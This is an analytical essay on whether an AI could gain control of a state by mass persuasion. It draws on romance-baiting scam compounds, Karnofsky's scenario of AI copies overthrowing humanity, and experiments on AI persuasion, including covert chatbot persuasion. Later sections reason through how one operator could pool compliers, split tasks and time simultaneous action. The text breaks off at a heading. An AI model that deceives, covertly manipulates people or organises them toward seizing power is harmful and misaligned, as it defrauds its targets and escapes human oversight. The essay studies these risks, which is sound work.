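None of these frauds or movements gained control of a country just by persuading large numbers of strangers, so "never" is accurate for mass outreach on its own. But it is misleading if we count political movements as past cases, because Lenin and Hitler did use mass appeals on the way to power. "Rarely" is also true, but it suggests that every attempt has the same small chance, when the Nazis' chances, for example, were far better in 1932 than in 1928.

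The premise should therefore be that mass outreach has led to control of a state only when combined with an organisation and a crisis. Those two conditions were not enough, since Germany's Communists also had a mass party during the Depression and lost. Hitler also needed help from people already in power, and Lenin needed armed men whom the old government could no longer command. Six famous cases can't rule out other routes to power.

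This wording supports the bounding argument less than "never" would. Crises happen whether or not an AI causes them, and an operator who can wait needs only one. The bound then depends mostly on whether an AI could turn scattered people who comply with its requests into an organisation that is ready when a government weakens. The scam gangs provide little evidence on this, because they never tried to organise their victims.

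## Whether labour was the limit, and whether AI removes it

Somebody has to talk to people before an operator can organise those who comply, and so far that has taken human time. A worker in a scam compound can keep dozens of text conversations going, but not thousands. AI could achieve much more than past operations did, but only if a shortage of such workers was what held those operations back.

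### Two claims about labour

Beth Barnes argues in *Risks from AI persuasion* that labour has limited what persuasion campaigns can achieve. Political adverts and canvassers get a few minutes of a person's attention and change few minds. Barnes thinks that friends and partners, who get years, change people's views far more, although she admits that good data are hard to find. On this view, campaigns have had small effects partly because they don't have enough people to befriend every target. An AI could have a large effect without being more persuasive than a charismatic spouse if it got a similar share of the person's time.

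Barnes assumes that people will spend that much time with AI companions, assistants, tutors or therapists. She expects this to take several years, so her argument matters only if far more capable systems take longer than that to arrive. She also sees a difficulty with training, because developers can easily ask people what they think straight after a chat, but the answers may not match what those people believe or do months later. She gave a 30% chance, a figure she calls "very made-up", that developers could build a companion with a spouse's influence at least a year before AI could make long-term plans.

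A conversation also takes up the target's time, and AI replaces only the person talking to the target. An operator with unlimited chatbots would still have to compete with work, family and other operators' chatbots for that time.

Holden Karnofsky's argument is about the number of AI workers, not about persuasion. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), he estimates that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. He measures computation in floating-point operations, which are basic steps of arithmetic. He assumes that training takes 10³⁰ of them and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ per second:

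10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years of running time

Karnofsky adapts these figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra on how much computation human-level AI might need. He assumes the system arrives around 2036, can do any job a person can do remotely, and takes far more computation to train than to run. He also assumes that running each copy takes a tenth of the computation in Cotra's central estimate. Using her estimate would cut the number of copies to about 30 million. For the sake of argument, he supposes that the copies all work together to overthrow humanity. Recruiting human allies is only one of the methods he imagines, alongside hacking, financial trading and weapons research.

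Estimates for nearer dates are mostly smaller. *Counting AGIs* quotes Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, as expecting that by about 2027 the computers that train a model will be able to run "millions of instances" of it. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025) estimated that OpenAI could deploy about 7 million for tasks that AI could already do, and called the calculation speculative. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimated that all the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once using the best models.

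Even 33 million agents could talk to 3.2 billion people a day, if each agent held one conversation at a time and gave 96 people 15 minutes each. Most of the chips that could run them will be busy with other work, but one ten-thousandth of the agents could still reach about 317,000 people a day. An operator would have to pay for long conversations and get its messages past platforms that block them, but a worldwide shortage of chips is unlikely to stop it.

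### Whether workers were scarce

The scam compounds' staffing shows that conversation takes a lot of labour, but not that the gangs are short of it. At one Philippine compound, most workers earned about $409 a month, or $4,900 a year, while rough estimates put the industry's takings at $128,000 or more per worker. Gangs also pay for housing, guards and bribes, but if an extra worker brought in anything close to the average, a gang would still gain by hiring many more.

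Perhaps an extra worker brings in much less than the average, because the gang has already found the easiest victims or has too few senior operators to take their money. AI typists would then add little too. Or perhaps gangs want more workers but cannot traffic, house and supervise enough of them. AI would then help a great deal, since software doesn't need to be housed or guarded. We could tell which explanation is right if we knew what a gang earned before and after it added staff, but gangs do not publish those figures.

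Labour was a much weaker limit on spam and propaganda posts. By 2008 spammers needed almost no labour to make first contact, yet hardly anyone bought from them. A propaganda post takes the same effort to write whether a hundred people see it or a million. The labour argument therefore applies mainly to long personal conversations, which romance-baiting depends on and a recruiter would probably need too.

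### When one task becomes free

Replacing a gang's typists with AI raises its output only until another task becomes the limit. In the Myanmar division that Gressel and colleagues mapped, about 261 of the 300 staff (87%) did text work, and the other 39 did everything else.

Suppose that an AI takes over all the text work at no cost, and that the 39 are already handling as many victims as they can. If the gang gets rid of the 261 typists, its output does not rise at all. It only saves their wages, which at $409 a month would come to about $1.3 million a year, or 3% of the $38 million that 300 workers would bring in at the average rate. If the gang instead moves all 261 to the remaining tasks, 300 people are doing what 39 did before, and output can rise by a factor of at most:

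300 ÷ 39 ≈ 7.7

Computer scientists call this calculation Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much faster a program can run when they speed up only part of it. If AI takes over a share *s* of the labour and everyone it replaces moves to the remaining tasks, the largest possible gain is 1/(1 − *s*). The gain rises steeply as *s* approaches 1, from 7.7 times at 87% to 20 times at 95% and 100 times at 99%. The factor of 7.7 therefore holds only until AI takes over some of the remaining work.

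A limit outside the gang may take effect sooner. Suppose the gang launders its takings through an outside network that could handle only twice the current amount. The table shows each quantity as a multiple of its level before automation, and output is the smaller of the two capacities.

| What the gang does | What its staff can handle | What the launderers can handle | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
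| Keeps human typists | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Uses AI and gets rid of the typists | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Uses AI and retrains 26 typists | 1.7 | 2 | 1.7 |
| Uses AI and retrains all 261 | 7.7 | 2 | 2 |
| Retrains all 261 and finds launderers with five times the capacity | 7.7 | 10 | 7.7 |

Once the gang has retrained 26 people, retraining the other 235 raises output only from 1.7 to 2, because laundering has become the limit.

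The figure of 7.7 is too high if typists make poor replacements for senior operators, which is likely, since insiders say gangs trust only their best people with the last stage. It is also too high if gangs can't find 7.7 times as many victims. But it may be too low because managers would have less to do without 261 people to supervise. It may also be too low because a gang with far more conversations could pass only the richest and most trusting targets to its senior operators, and so take more money from the same number of victims.

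If the whole industry grew by this factor, annual regional losses would rise from $88.3 billion, the lowest estimate for 2025, to about $680 billion. That is more than INTERPOL's estimate for financial fraud worldwide. Banks and governments would probably react long before losses reached that level, and the gangs would still have money rather than control of a state.

### A week of texting

The calculation assumes that an AI can do the text work as well as the people it replaces. Gressel and colleagues tested something close to this in a seven-day experiment. They enrolled 32 volunteers, mostly through a university, and told them the study was about how people form relationships online. Each volunteer spent at least 15 minutes a day messaging each of two partners on WhatsApp, without knowing that one was an AI. Both partners followed a week-long plan based on scammers' playbooks, but kept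 the conversations platonic. The AI partner used two commercial models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, with added software that kept track of earlier days and made its messages look typed by a person.

On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Of the 22 people who completed the study, 46% complied with the AI's request and 18% with the human's, or about 10 people and 4. The volunteers also rated the AI higher on overall trust, and one called its company "almost addictive". They sent the AI between 70% and 80% of their messages.

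With so few people, luck could explain part of the gap. Every volunteer had both partners, so only those who complied with just one of them help show which was more effective. If the four who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, then six people complied only with the AI and nobody complied only with the human. If the two partners were equally effective, a split at least that uneven would happen about 3% of the time. If nobody complied with both, the split is ten to four, and one at least that uneven would happen about 18% of the time.

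A further problem is that ten volunteers dropped out, which the researchers attribute to lack of time or interest. If all ten would have refused both requests, the rates fall to 31% and 13%, with the AI's still two and a half times as high. But if some left because they disliked one partner, the true gap could be larger or smaller.

The human partners worked at the university and had six hours of training. They had neither a scammer's months of practice nor the threat of a beating for missing a quota. They also recommended a puzzle game, while the AI recommended a productivity tool and gave different reasons for installing it. Some volunteers may simply have preferred the productivity tool.

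This does not show how many strangers would comply. The volunteers had agreed to chat every day, and the partners introduced themselves as part of the study team, so the experiment skipped the first contact, when most real targets stop replying. Installing an app is also a much smaller request than handing over savings. After learning that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 identified it correctly. Gressel and colleagues think most recognised the signs only in hindsight, but some may have suspected earlier.

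The experiment is good evidence that an AI from early 2025 could keep up a friendship by text for a week, and weak evidence that it would outdo an experienced scammer. But a gang could replace its typists with an AI that was no better than an experienced scammer, and the best models are now much more capable than the two it tested.

### Getting the money out

Scammers can easily replace some of the things they depend on, but not others. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) examined this for spam by collecting nearly a billion links from junk email and making more than 100 purchases from the shops behind them. It found that a few companies dominated several parts of the business. A single Russian company had registered almost 40% of the web addresses, but this was a weak bottleneck because a spammer who lost an address could buy another for under a dollar.

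Payment was a much stronger limit. Just three banks handled the payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study. A shop that lost its bank needed days or weeks to open a new account, and few banks knowingly accepted such risky business. Levchenko and colleagues kept placing orders for another four months, and only one new bank appeared. They suggested that American card issuers refuse to pay the banks that served spammers, since the issuers could update a blacklist faster than the shops could open accounts. If the issuers had done so, sending ten times as many emails would have earned the spammers very little.

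Romance-baiting gangs mostly take cryptocurrency and bank transfers, so they may not share this weakness. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that criminals laundered more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency through scam-linked accounts in four years. Laundering capacity has evidently grown a great deal since 2011, and nobody knows its limit.

Laundering also seems to be a separate trade, which makes it harder to retrain typists for it. Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, analysed about 373,000 posts and comments from nine fraud communities on Dread, a dark-web forum. One community discussed how to defraud banks and another how to launder the proceeds. Only 259 people posted in both, compared with about 892 expected if people had chosen their communities at random. Laundering also drew more replies per post than any other part of the business,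 which the researchers take as a sign that the work is complicated.

Sundriyal and colleagues found little interest in AI in those two communities, which had 8 of the 1,102 mentions of AI. They would have had about 52 if AI came up as often there as in the nine communities overall. The first mention in the laundering community came 27 months after ChatGPT's release. This suggests that AI has done less for laundering than for hacking, where most of the mentions were. But people may use AI without discussing it, and the launderers who serve the compounds may not use this English-language forum.

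*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) also names cashing out as a barrier to growth for many kinds of cybercrime, along with administration and customer service. AI agents could plausibly take over much of the administration and customer service. Cashing out is harder to automate because banks and police try to prevent it.

An operator that wants information, votes or work instead of money has less need for a money launderer. But it then has to instruct the people who comply and check what they do, which also takes labour.

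### What scammers use AI for

Scammers adopted AI quickly, but mostly to help their workers rather than replace them. All 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues asked in 2024 and 2025 used ChatGPT, mostly pasting in text to polish their English, translate messages or draft a reply from the chat so far. They also used face-swapping software for short video calls. Fewer than 35% described trials of automation, such as one worker using AI to answer several victims at once.

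None of the insiders described an AI that built a victim's trust from start to finish or ran a whole scam. They said cost was the main barrier, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than access to the models. Gressel and colleagues nevertheless expect AI to fully automate the early stages as prices fall and raids make compounds harder to run.

The insiders' cost comparison may already be out of date. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If the cost of conversation has fallen as fast, a chat that cost a dollar at the end of 2024 costs less than a cent now. The estimate comes from tests of maths, science and games of skill, so the cost of faking a convincing friendship may have fallen more slowly. Gangs may also have spent the savings on better models.

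OpenAI found a similar pattern of gradual adoption after disrupting more than 40 networks that broke its rules. Its report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says that the operators were repeatedly adding AI to the way they already worked instead of designing new operations around it. One example was a scam network that appeared to be in Cambodia.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes another network that went further. It ran social media adverts for a fake dating agency aimed at Indonesian men. The adverts led to a chatbot that played a flirtatious receptionist and sent the men to the messaging app Telegram. There, automated messages and workers using ChatGPT continued the conversation, before a "mentor" who also used ChatGPT pressed the men to pay for a series of tasks. OpenAI thought the network was probably defrauding hundreds of victims a month. The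 scammers' messages suggested that they took in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this.

If the network took $5,000 a day from 300 victims a month, for example, each victim lost about $500. A compound that spends weeks on each victim would usually drop people with so little to take. Automation may therefore have made poorer victims worth pursuing, although scammers also ran cheap, quick frauds before AI. OpenAI thought the adverts did much to attract victims, so the network's reach depended on buying adverts as well as producing conversation.

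In a more recent case, a gang used AI but still sought people to message targets. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), published on 31 July, describes a network that probably operated in or around Poipet, a Cambodian city known for scam compounds. OpenAI banned its accounts earlier in the year after a tip from WhatsApp. The network ran investment, romance, gambling and police-impersonation scams, and may have dealt with hundreds of targets. It used ChatGPT to create false identities, translate messages, record its workers' debts and fines, and write job adverts for human "chatters" that promised flights, meals, accommodation and visas. The gang would probably not have offered these benefits if ChatGPT had already made chatters unnecessary.

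OpenAI's cases leave out any gang that ran its own model, and interviews with trafficked workers would miss any gang that was fully automated. The evidence shows that many scammers still relied on people when the researchers and OpenAI observed them, but it can't rule out that others had stopped.

Smaller-scale cybercriminals seem to have gained less. Hughes and colleagues drew on a database of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels and later extended their sample to July 2026. They found that AI had mainly helped with some romance scams and with work that criminals had already largely automated, such as running social media bots and manipulating search results. Beginners got little from it and still preferred ready-made scripts. The apparent developers of one chatbot sold for crime admitted that it was little more than ChatGPT without its restrictions.

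Hughes and colleagues also found that the restrictions on mainstream models frustrated many forum users, whose tricks for evading them often stopped working within days. Such restrictions do less to stop romance-baiting, because most of its messages look like ordinary friendly chat. The researchers did not set out to cover organised crime groups, so their findings are better evidence about lone fraudsters than about the compounds.

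The researchers describe a possible future in which someone sells a complete "cybercrime-gang-in-a-box", letting one person run an operation that now takes many. They have found little evidence of widespread disruption on that scale so far. But if AI replaces the typists, it could change who can run these scams, even if the largest gangs take no more money than before. A group would still need something like the 39 specialists in the Myanmar division, but not a compound for 261 typists or officials to protect it. Many more groups could assemble 39 people than 300, and the police would find them harder to locate in ordinary flats.

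## What tailoring adds

Cheaper labour lets an operator hold more conversations but doesn't make any of them more persuasive, whereas tailoring might. An AI could read everything a person has posted online and write each message for that person alone, which no gang or propaganda office has the staff to do for millions of people.

People who make this claim often run together four different abilities, and human operations already had some of them.

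| Ability | Example | Did human operations have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tailoring to personal data | Mentioning the target's faith, job or politics | Scam gangs did, after asking questions. Propagandists mostly sent everyone the same thing. |
| Answering objections | Explaining why a withdrawal is late | Scam gangs did. Posts and broadcasts cannot. |
| Sustained contact | Writing every day for two months | Romance-baiting gangs did. Propagandists rarely did. |
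| Skill | Finding better arguments, faster | Gangs had a few experts and saved them for the last stage. |

Romance-baiting gangs already tailor their messages, answer doubts and stay in touch for weeks, so their takings include what those methods earn. Propagandists mostly haven't used these methods, so their weak results are a poorer guide than the gangs' takings to what an AI could achieve by talking to people one at a time.

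### Personal data

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on this question. In total, 76,977 UK adults chatted with 19 AI models about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position on a 100-point scale before and after the chat, which lasted nine minutes on average.

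The team tried three ways of using personal data. The simplest was to give the AI the person's initial rating and their written reasons for it. They also trained models on conversations that came with this information and nine further details, such as age and party. Finally, they trained a separate model to predict which of several replies would best persuade that person. Using personal data moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points on average (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point.

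The average chat in these experiments moved opinions by 9.4 points, and personal data accounted for about 5% of that. If personal data raised compliance rates in the same proportion, an operator who would otherwise get 1,000 people to comply would get about 50 more.

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) seemed to find a much larger benefit. They had 900 Americans debate either another person or GPT-4 for ten minutes, each defending a randomly assigned side. Some opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Compared with a human without these facts, GPT-4 with them had 81% higher odds of winning more agreement (95% interval 26% to 161%). Without the facts, GPT-4's odds were 22% higher, a difference that could be due to chance. Humans who received the facts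 did no better than humans who didn't, but they had no extra time to read them.

This is weaker evidence for personal data than it first appeared. In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (*Author Correction*) reported a calculation error in their comparison of GPT-4 with and without the facts. The corrected odds are 49% higher with the facts, but the interval runs from 3% lower to 128% higher, so the experiment is compatible with a large benefit or with none.

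The two designs also differ in ways that could make personal data more useful in a debate. GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences at each stage, so it had to choose its argument well, while the AI in the larger experiments could try many arguments in one chat. People in those chats could also explain what they thought, so even an AI with no personal data soon learned something about them. The debaters defended an assigned side, so they might have revealed little about their own views. Most of them ended up more attached to that side, except when they faced GPT-4 with the six facts.

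Results for short written messages are mixed. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, found that ChatGPT's messages had more influence when they matched the reader's psychological profile. But Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, found that messages GPT-4 tailored to readers' politics and demographics were no more persuasive than its best generic message. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, ran two similar experiments with charity appeals. In one, personalised appeals raised more money. In the other, appeals written for the wrong sort of person were less effective, so an operator with bad data could do worse than one with no data.

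Even a small gain from tailoring could matter in a close election. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) estimates that matching political adverts to personality would win over an extra 2,490 of every 100,000 people who saw them. However, the study asked people to rate how persuasive the adverts were, and those ratings are easier to change than votes.

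### Answering objections

Conversation seems to add more than personal data does. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues also had some people read a 200-word message from the AI instead of talking to it. Talking to GPT-4o moved opinions 2.9 points (41%) further than reading its message did, and talking to GPT-4.5 moved them 3.6 points (52%) further. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

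These figures probably overstate the value of answering objections, because people who talked to the AI also spent longer on the subject and read more of its arguments. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interactive nor customised messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. I give more weight to the larger experiments, but even a 52% gain would not make the very small effects of most propaganda large. A propagandist who could get people to start a conversation would gain more from the extra attention people give it.

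### Weeks of contact

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether an AI assistant could covertly change people's political views. They built a chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version that argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The others used an ordinary version. At the end, some of those with the ordinary version had a single chat with an AI that openly argued against their view.

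The eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, with a 95% interval from −1.6 to 3.7. The one open conversation shifted it by 21 points. On a more sensitive measure that combined three questions, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero, and the open effect was 0.36.

The covert group received very little persuasion in those eight weeks. The chatbot raised basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never came across it, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. Participants averaged 3.0 conversations that mentioned it when the chatbot argued in favour and 1.8 when it argued against. A typical one had 54 words on the subject, which comes to roughly 100 to 160 words over the eight weeks, compared with 212 in the single open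 chat.

The lack of openings doesn't explain everything. The estimated effect on people who received the arguments was still only 0.068 standard deviations. People whose habits gave the chatbot the most openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. A passing remark may be much weaker than an argument. Some of the covert effect may also have faded before the final survey, whereas the researchers measured the open effect immediately.

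Participants in the covert group were also slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would have to persuade more aggressively to have a larger effect, which would make it easier to catch.

The experiment is good evidence against the fear that a few hidden instructions to a popular chatbot could swing public opinion. It is much weaker evidence about romance-baiting, in which the operator spends weeks building a relationship and can bring up investments whenever the target seems ready.

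Other experiments suggest that time matters more to such a relationship than personal data. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people ask an AI for relationship advice on five consecutive days. For some of them, the AI could draw on earlier chats or on their answers to a long questionnaire. Changes in how close, competent and useful the AI seemed came more from repeated contact than from this information. The AI wasn't trying to persuade anyone, so the study doesn't show whether people who felt close to it would have done more for it. Gressel and colleagues' week of texting suggests that they might, but the only request in that study was to install a harmless app.

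Repeated contact can also make people harder to persuade. In *Import AI 414*, Clark describes a study in which 1,242 Americans took a quiz while a human or an AI tried to steer their answers. The AI was more persuasive, but its influence shrank as the quiz went on, perhaps because people learned to recognise its style. An AI that tries to win someone over for months would have to avoid this decline.

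### Skill

Better training and instructions increased persuasiveness far more than personal data did in the 2025 experiments. Extra training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27%. In the most effective kind of training, Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 past conversations to teach a model to predict which replies would change people's minds. The persuading AI then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one this model predicted would be most persuasive.

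This is a small version of the hypothetical trial and error on millions of conversations described in the Center on Long-Term Risk essay. It raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, matching a version of GPT-4o. For models that large companies had already trained extensively, it added an average of only about 0.6 points. Learning from past conversations may therefore help a gang with a cheap model catch up more than it improves the best models.

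The AI was most persuasive when instructed to fill the conversation with facts and evidence. It then moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when its only instruction was to be as persuasive as possible. But 30% of the AI's claims were inaccurate in the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, compared with 16% on average.

Facts also seem to explain why AI beat elite debaters in the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues. The 56 debaters included four world champions, and all had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid research. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When it was limited to human speed and length, it made only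 about 12, and its lead disappeared.

In the donation test, the AI was more than three times as effective as the professional canvassers, whose firm had already raised £824,297 for the same charity. More people donated after talking to the AI than after talking to a canvasser, and those who donated gave more. The AI's instructions were to explain what a donation would achieve.

The AI won over 48% of opponents, 1.4 to 2 times the 24% to 34% won over by the different groups of human persuaders. Donations improved by a factor of about 3.2. These gains are large for an election campaign or a charity, but if a compliance rate rose by a similar factor, an operator would gain far less than by holding a thousand times as many conversations.

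Skill could matter more by removing a bottleneck. A scam gang trusts only a few people with the last stage of a scam. An AI that persuades as well as they do could handle that stage too, and the gang could then run more scams until it ran out of victims or ways to launder the money.

### A different persuader for everyone

Some people who expect AI to become superhumanly persuasive argue that a system that could imitate every gifted salesperson, politician and cult leader would reach many people whom any single human would miss. None of these persuaders can win over everybody, but most people may be susceptible to at least one. Supporters call this the convex hull argument, after the geometric term for the smallest shape without dents that encloses a set of points.

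A simple calculation shows how powerful this could be. Suppose that there are *k* persuaders, that each can win over a share *q* of the population, and that being susceptible to one has nothing to do with being susceptible to another. The share of people whom at least one of them could win over is:

1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ

If 20 persuaders can each win over 10% of people, and their successes are independent, at least one of them could win over 88% of people. But if the same gullible people fall for all 20, the total stays at 10%. The AI also has to match each person with the right persuader. If it picks one at random and gets a single chance, it wins over only 10% in either case. The argument for tailoring therefore requires that people differ in what persuades them, and that the AI can either tell which persuader will work on each person or keep trying without making the person suspicious.

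Two sets of experiments come close to testing what tailoring adds. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models a "Mega" prompt that described six persuasion strategies and let the models use any of them. The strategies included storytelling, appealing to the listener's moral values and drawing out the listener's views before arguing. This prompt did at least 0.9 points worse than one that told the models to use facts.

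Letting the AI choose its strategy did better when the aim was to get people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) used a similar prompt to get people to sign real petitions. The prompt raised the share who signed by 23.7 percentage points, compared with 21.2 for the best single strategy, which was helping people plan when and how they would act. If people differed greatly in what persuaded them to act and the AI could tell, the gap should have been much wider.

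Two other results count against the argument. If people's personal details showed which approach suited whom, they should have added more than 0.43 points. And in the 2026 study, a single approach worked in nearly every group the researchers compared, such as groups with different politics or ages. An AI that relied on facts was clearly more persuasive than the humans in 45 of the 49 groups.

However, all these strategies came from an anonymous partner in one short chat. The argument is about people who have charisma, status or a shared history with their listeners, and an AI can't acquire these by changing its rhetoric. It could fake some of them online. Scam gangs already pose as lovers, investors and police officers, but each worker usually drops a target who doesn't respond. An AI could come back a month later as somebody else. The best test would be to try a different persuader on people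 whom the first had failed to move, which the researchers did not set out to do.

I think the argument is right that the share of people who would comply with at least one persuader is higher than the share who would comply with any particular one. But the experiments give little reason to think an AI can get much closer to that higher share by changing its style of argument.

### From opinions to costly acts

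An operator who seeks power needs people to act, sometimes in risky or illegal ways, and how well an AI changes opinions is a poor guide to how well it gets people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues measured both in two experiments with 14,779 UK adults. Talking to an AI raised the share who signed a petition with their real name and email address by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second. In the second experiment, giving people facts about the issue was the most effective approach for changing opinions and the least effective for getting signatures. With so few versions to compare, the researchers could have missed a moderate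 link, but a strong one looks unlikely.

The AI changed opinions mostly among people who had not supported the petition, but it raised signatures mostly among those who already did, which suits an operator looking for recruits.

The effect seems to shrink as the request becomes more demanding. Participants in the first experiment could also click a button up to 100 times to raise money for the cause. The AI got them to make only 2.3 more clicks on average, and this effect was no longer clear when the researchers left out one of the eight petitions. Clicks and signatures are hard to compare, but neither takes much effort. Caffier and colleagues place small donations at the low end of a scale that runs up to long-term volunteering and major personal sacrifice, and their participants had just 10 cents to give. Researchers can't ethically ask people to commit crimes, so experiments are unlikely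 to test the most demanding requests.

We can still work out how a given change in willingness would affect the number of people who act. Suppose that people act when their willingness passes some threshold, that willingness follows a bell curve, and that a conversation raises everyone's willingness by 0.36 standard deviations, which is how much the open chat about basic income shifted opinions.

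| Share who would act anyway | Share who would act after the conversation | Extra compliers among 10 million people |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64% | 1.4 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 4 in 10,000 | about 2,900 |

The rare act becomes almost four times as common, but the rise is only 0.03 percentage points, too small for any of these experiments to detect. This calculation assumes that everyone's willingness rises equally, which probably overstates the effect. Someone who fears prison may be no more willing to commit a crime after ten minutes of good arguments, and the bell curve may not describe such people at all.

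Deception can get around some of this reluctance by hiding what the request really involves. People who lose their savings to a romance-baiting scam thought they were making an investment, and the Peruvian school that held an event for Russian propagandists thought it was obeying its own superiors. An operator can tailor the false story as well as the argument, and experiments with honest requests don't measure how well that would work. Deception works less well when the act is plainly a crime, such as setting fire to a warehouse, because a story about a parcel or a prank won't make it look legal.

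Another obstacle is that persuasion fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect had disappeared. An operator who wants people to keep taking risks for months would have to keep talking to them. In the longest of these experiments, the attempt to do that lasted eight weeks and used little more than 100 words.

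## Putting every complier under one agenda

Cheaper labour and better persuasion bring an operator more compliers, but the result also depends on how the operator uses them. Scam companies compete, so they never pool their takings as they would under a common agenda. No scam gang or propaganda office has put large numbers of compliers to work on one plan, so a common agenda is the hardest of the three claimed differences to check against history.

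### What pooled scam money would buy

Money is the easiest thing to pool. The UN estimates that scam losses in the Asia-Pacific region were $88.3 billion to $114.1 billion in 2025, about as much as a major country spends on its military. That year the United Kingdom spent $89 billion and Germany, the world's fourth-largest military spender, spent $114 billion, according to SIPRI (2026), a peace research institute in Stockholm. The top of the UN's range is only 12% of what the United States spent.

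The gangs' profits are smaller than their victims' losses. In 2025 the UN estimated that scam centres made just under $40 billion a year in profit, according to Fortune. But UNODC's highest estimate of losses for 2023 was only $37 billion, probably because it left out victims in Europe and America. We therefore can't calculate a profit margin from these two figures.

One operator is also unlikely to capture the whole market. The largest one we know much about is Cambodia's Prince Group. Prosecutors say it took in up to $30 million a day at its peak, according to Fox Business' *Billions in bitcoin seized by DOJ from massive 'pig butchering' crypto scam*. A full year at that rate would bring in about $11 billion. The last row of the table assumes, for illustration, that 40% of this is profit.

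| Money counted | Billions of dollars a year | Similar military budget in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All regional scam losses, 2025 | 88.3 to 114.1 | United Kingdom (89.0) to Germany (114) |
| Estimated profits of scam centres | just under 40 | Spain (40.2) |
| Prince Group's alleged peak takings, for a full year | about 11 | Viet Nam (10.5) |
| The same takings, if 40% were profit | about 4.4 | Less than Iraq (6.4), which ranked 40th |

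An AI operator would save on wages and might take more from victims, so these figures are not a limit. But money buys less military power for a gang than for a government. Germany's budget maintains forces it built over decades, and its soldiers can train in the open. A gang that wanted tanks would have to find sellers willing to break the law, and the purchase would reveal what it was planning.

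A single fund is also easier to lose. According to the US Department of Justice's *Chairman of Prince Group Indicted for Operating Cambodian Forced Labor Scam Compounds*, Chen Zhi himself held the keys to the 127,271 bitcoins now in American custody. They were worth about $15 billion when the department announced the seizure and around $9 billion five months later. An unknown hacker reportedly stole them in 2020, according to ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists. Chen's lawyers contest the case, and the Prince Group accuses the United States of a "cash grab". Whoever is right, Chen lost all the bitcoins at once, which could not have happened if a hundred rival gangs had held them.

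Prosecutors also allege that Chen and his associates spent some of the proceeds on yachts, private jets and a Picasso, so we can't tell from their record how much power the money could have bought.

### What a plan adds to a sum

One plan can match people to tasks. Suppose 1,000 people comply and a project needs three skills. One complier in 100 has each skill, and the skills are statistically independent. If a single operator directs all 1,000, the chance that the group includes all three skills is over 99.9%. If 100 rival operators direct ten compliers each, the chance that at least one of them has all three skills in its group is only about 8%.

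Criminals can already get some of this benefit by hiring the launderers and other suppliers that many gangs share. But these suppliers work for gangs because they expect to be paid and then left alone. Many would refuse to help with an attempt to seize power, which would bring a much harsher response.

An operator can also split a task so that nobody who works on it sees the whole. This may raise the compliance rate, since more people will deliver a parcel than commit arson. But the project then fails if any part fails. If it has five parts and each recruit has a 50% chance of doing theirs, all five get done only 3% of the time. Giving each part to three people raises this to 51%, but triples the number of people the police might catch. Anyone who turns down the request may also report it.

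The third advantage is timing. If a hundred people act on the same morning, the authorities may not have enough staff to respond, whereas they could deal with the same people one by one, and learn from each case, if the actions were spread over a year. Simultaneous action can also draw in people the operator never contacted, because many people decide whether to join something based on how many others already have.

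### How one person can tip a crowd

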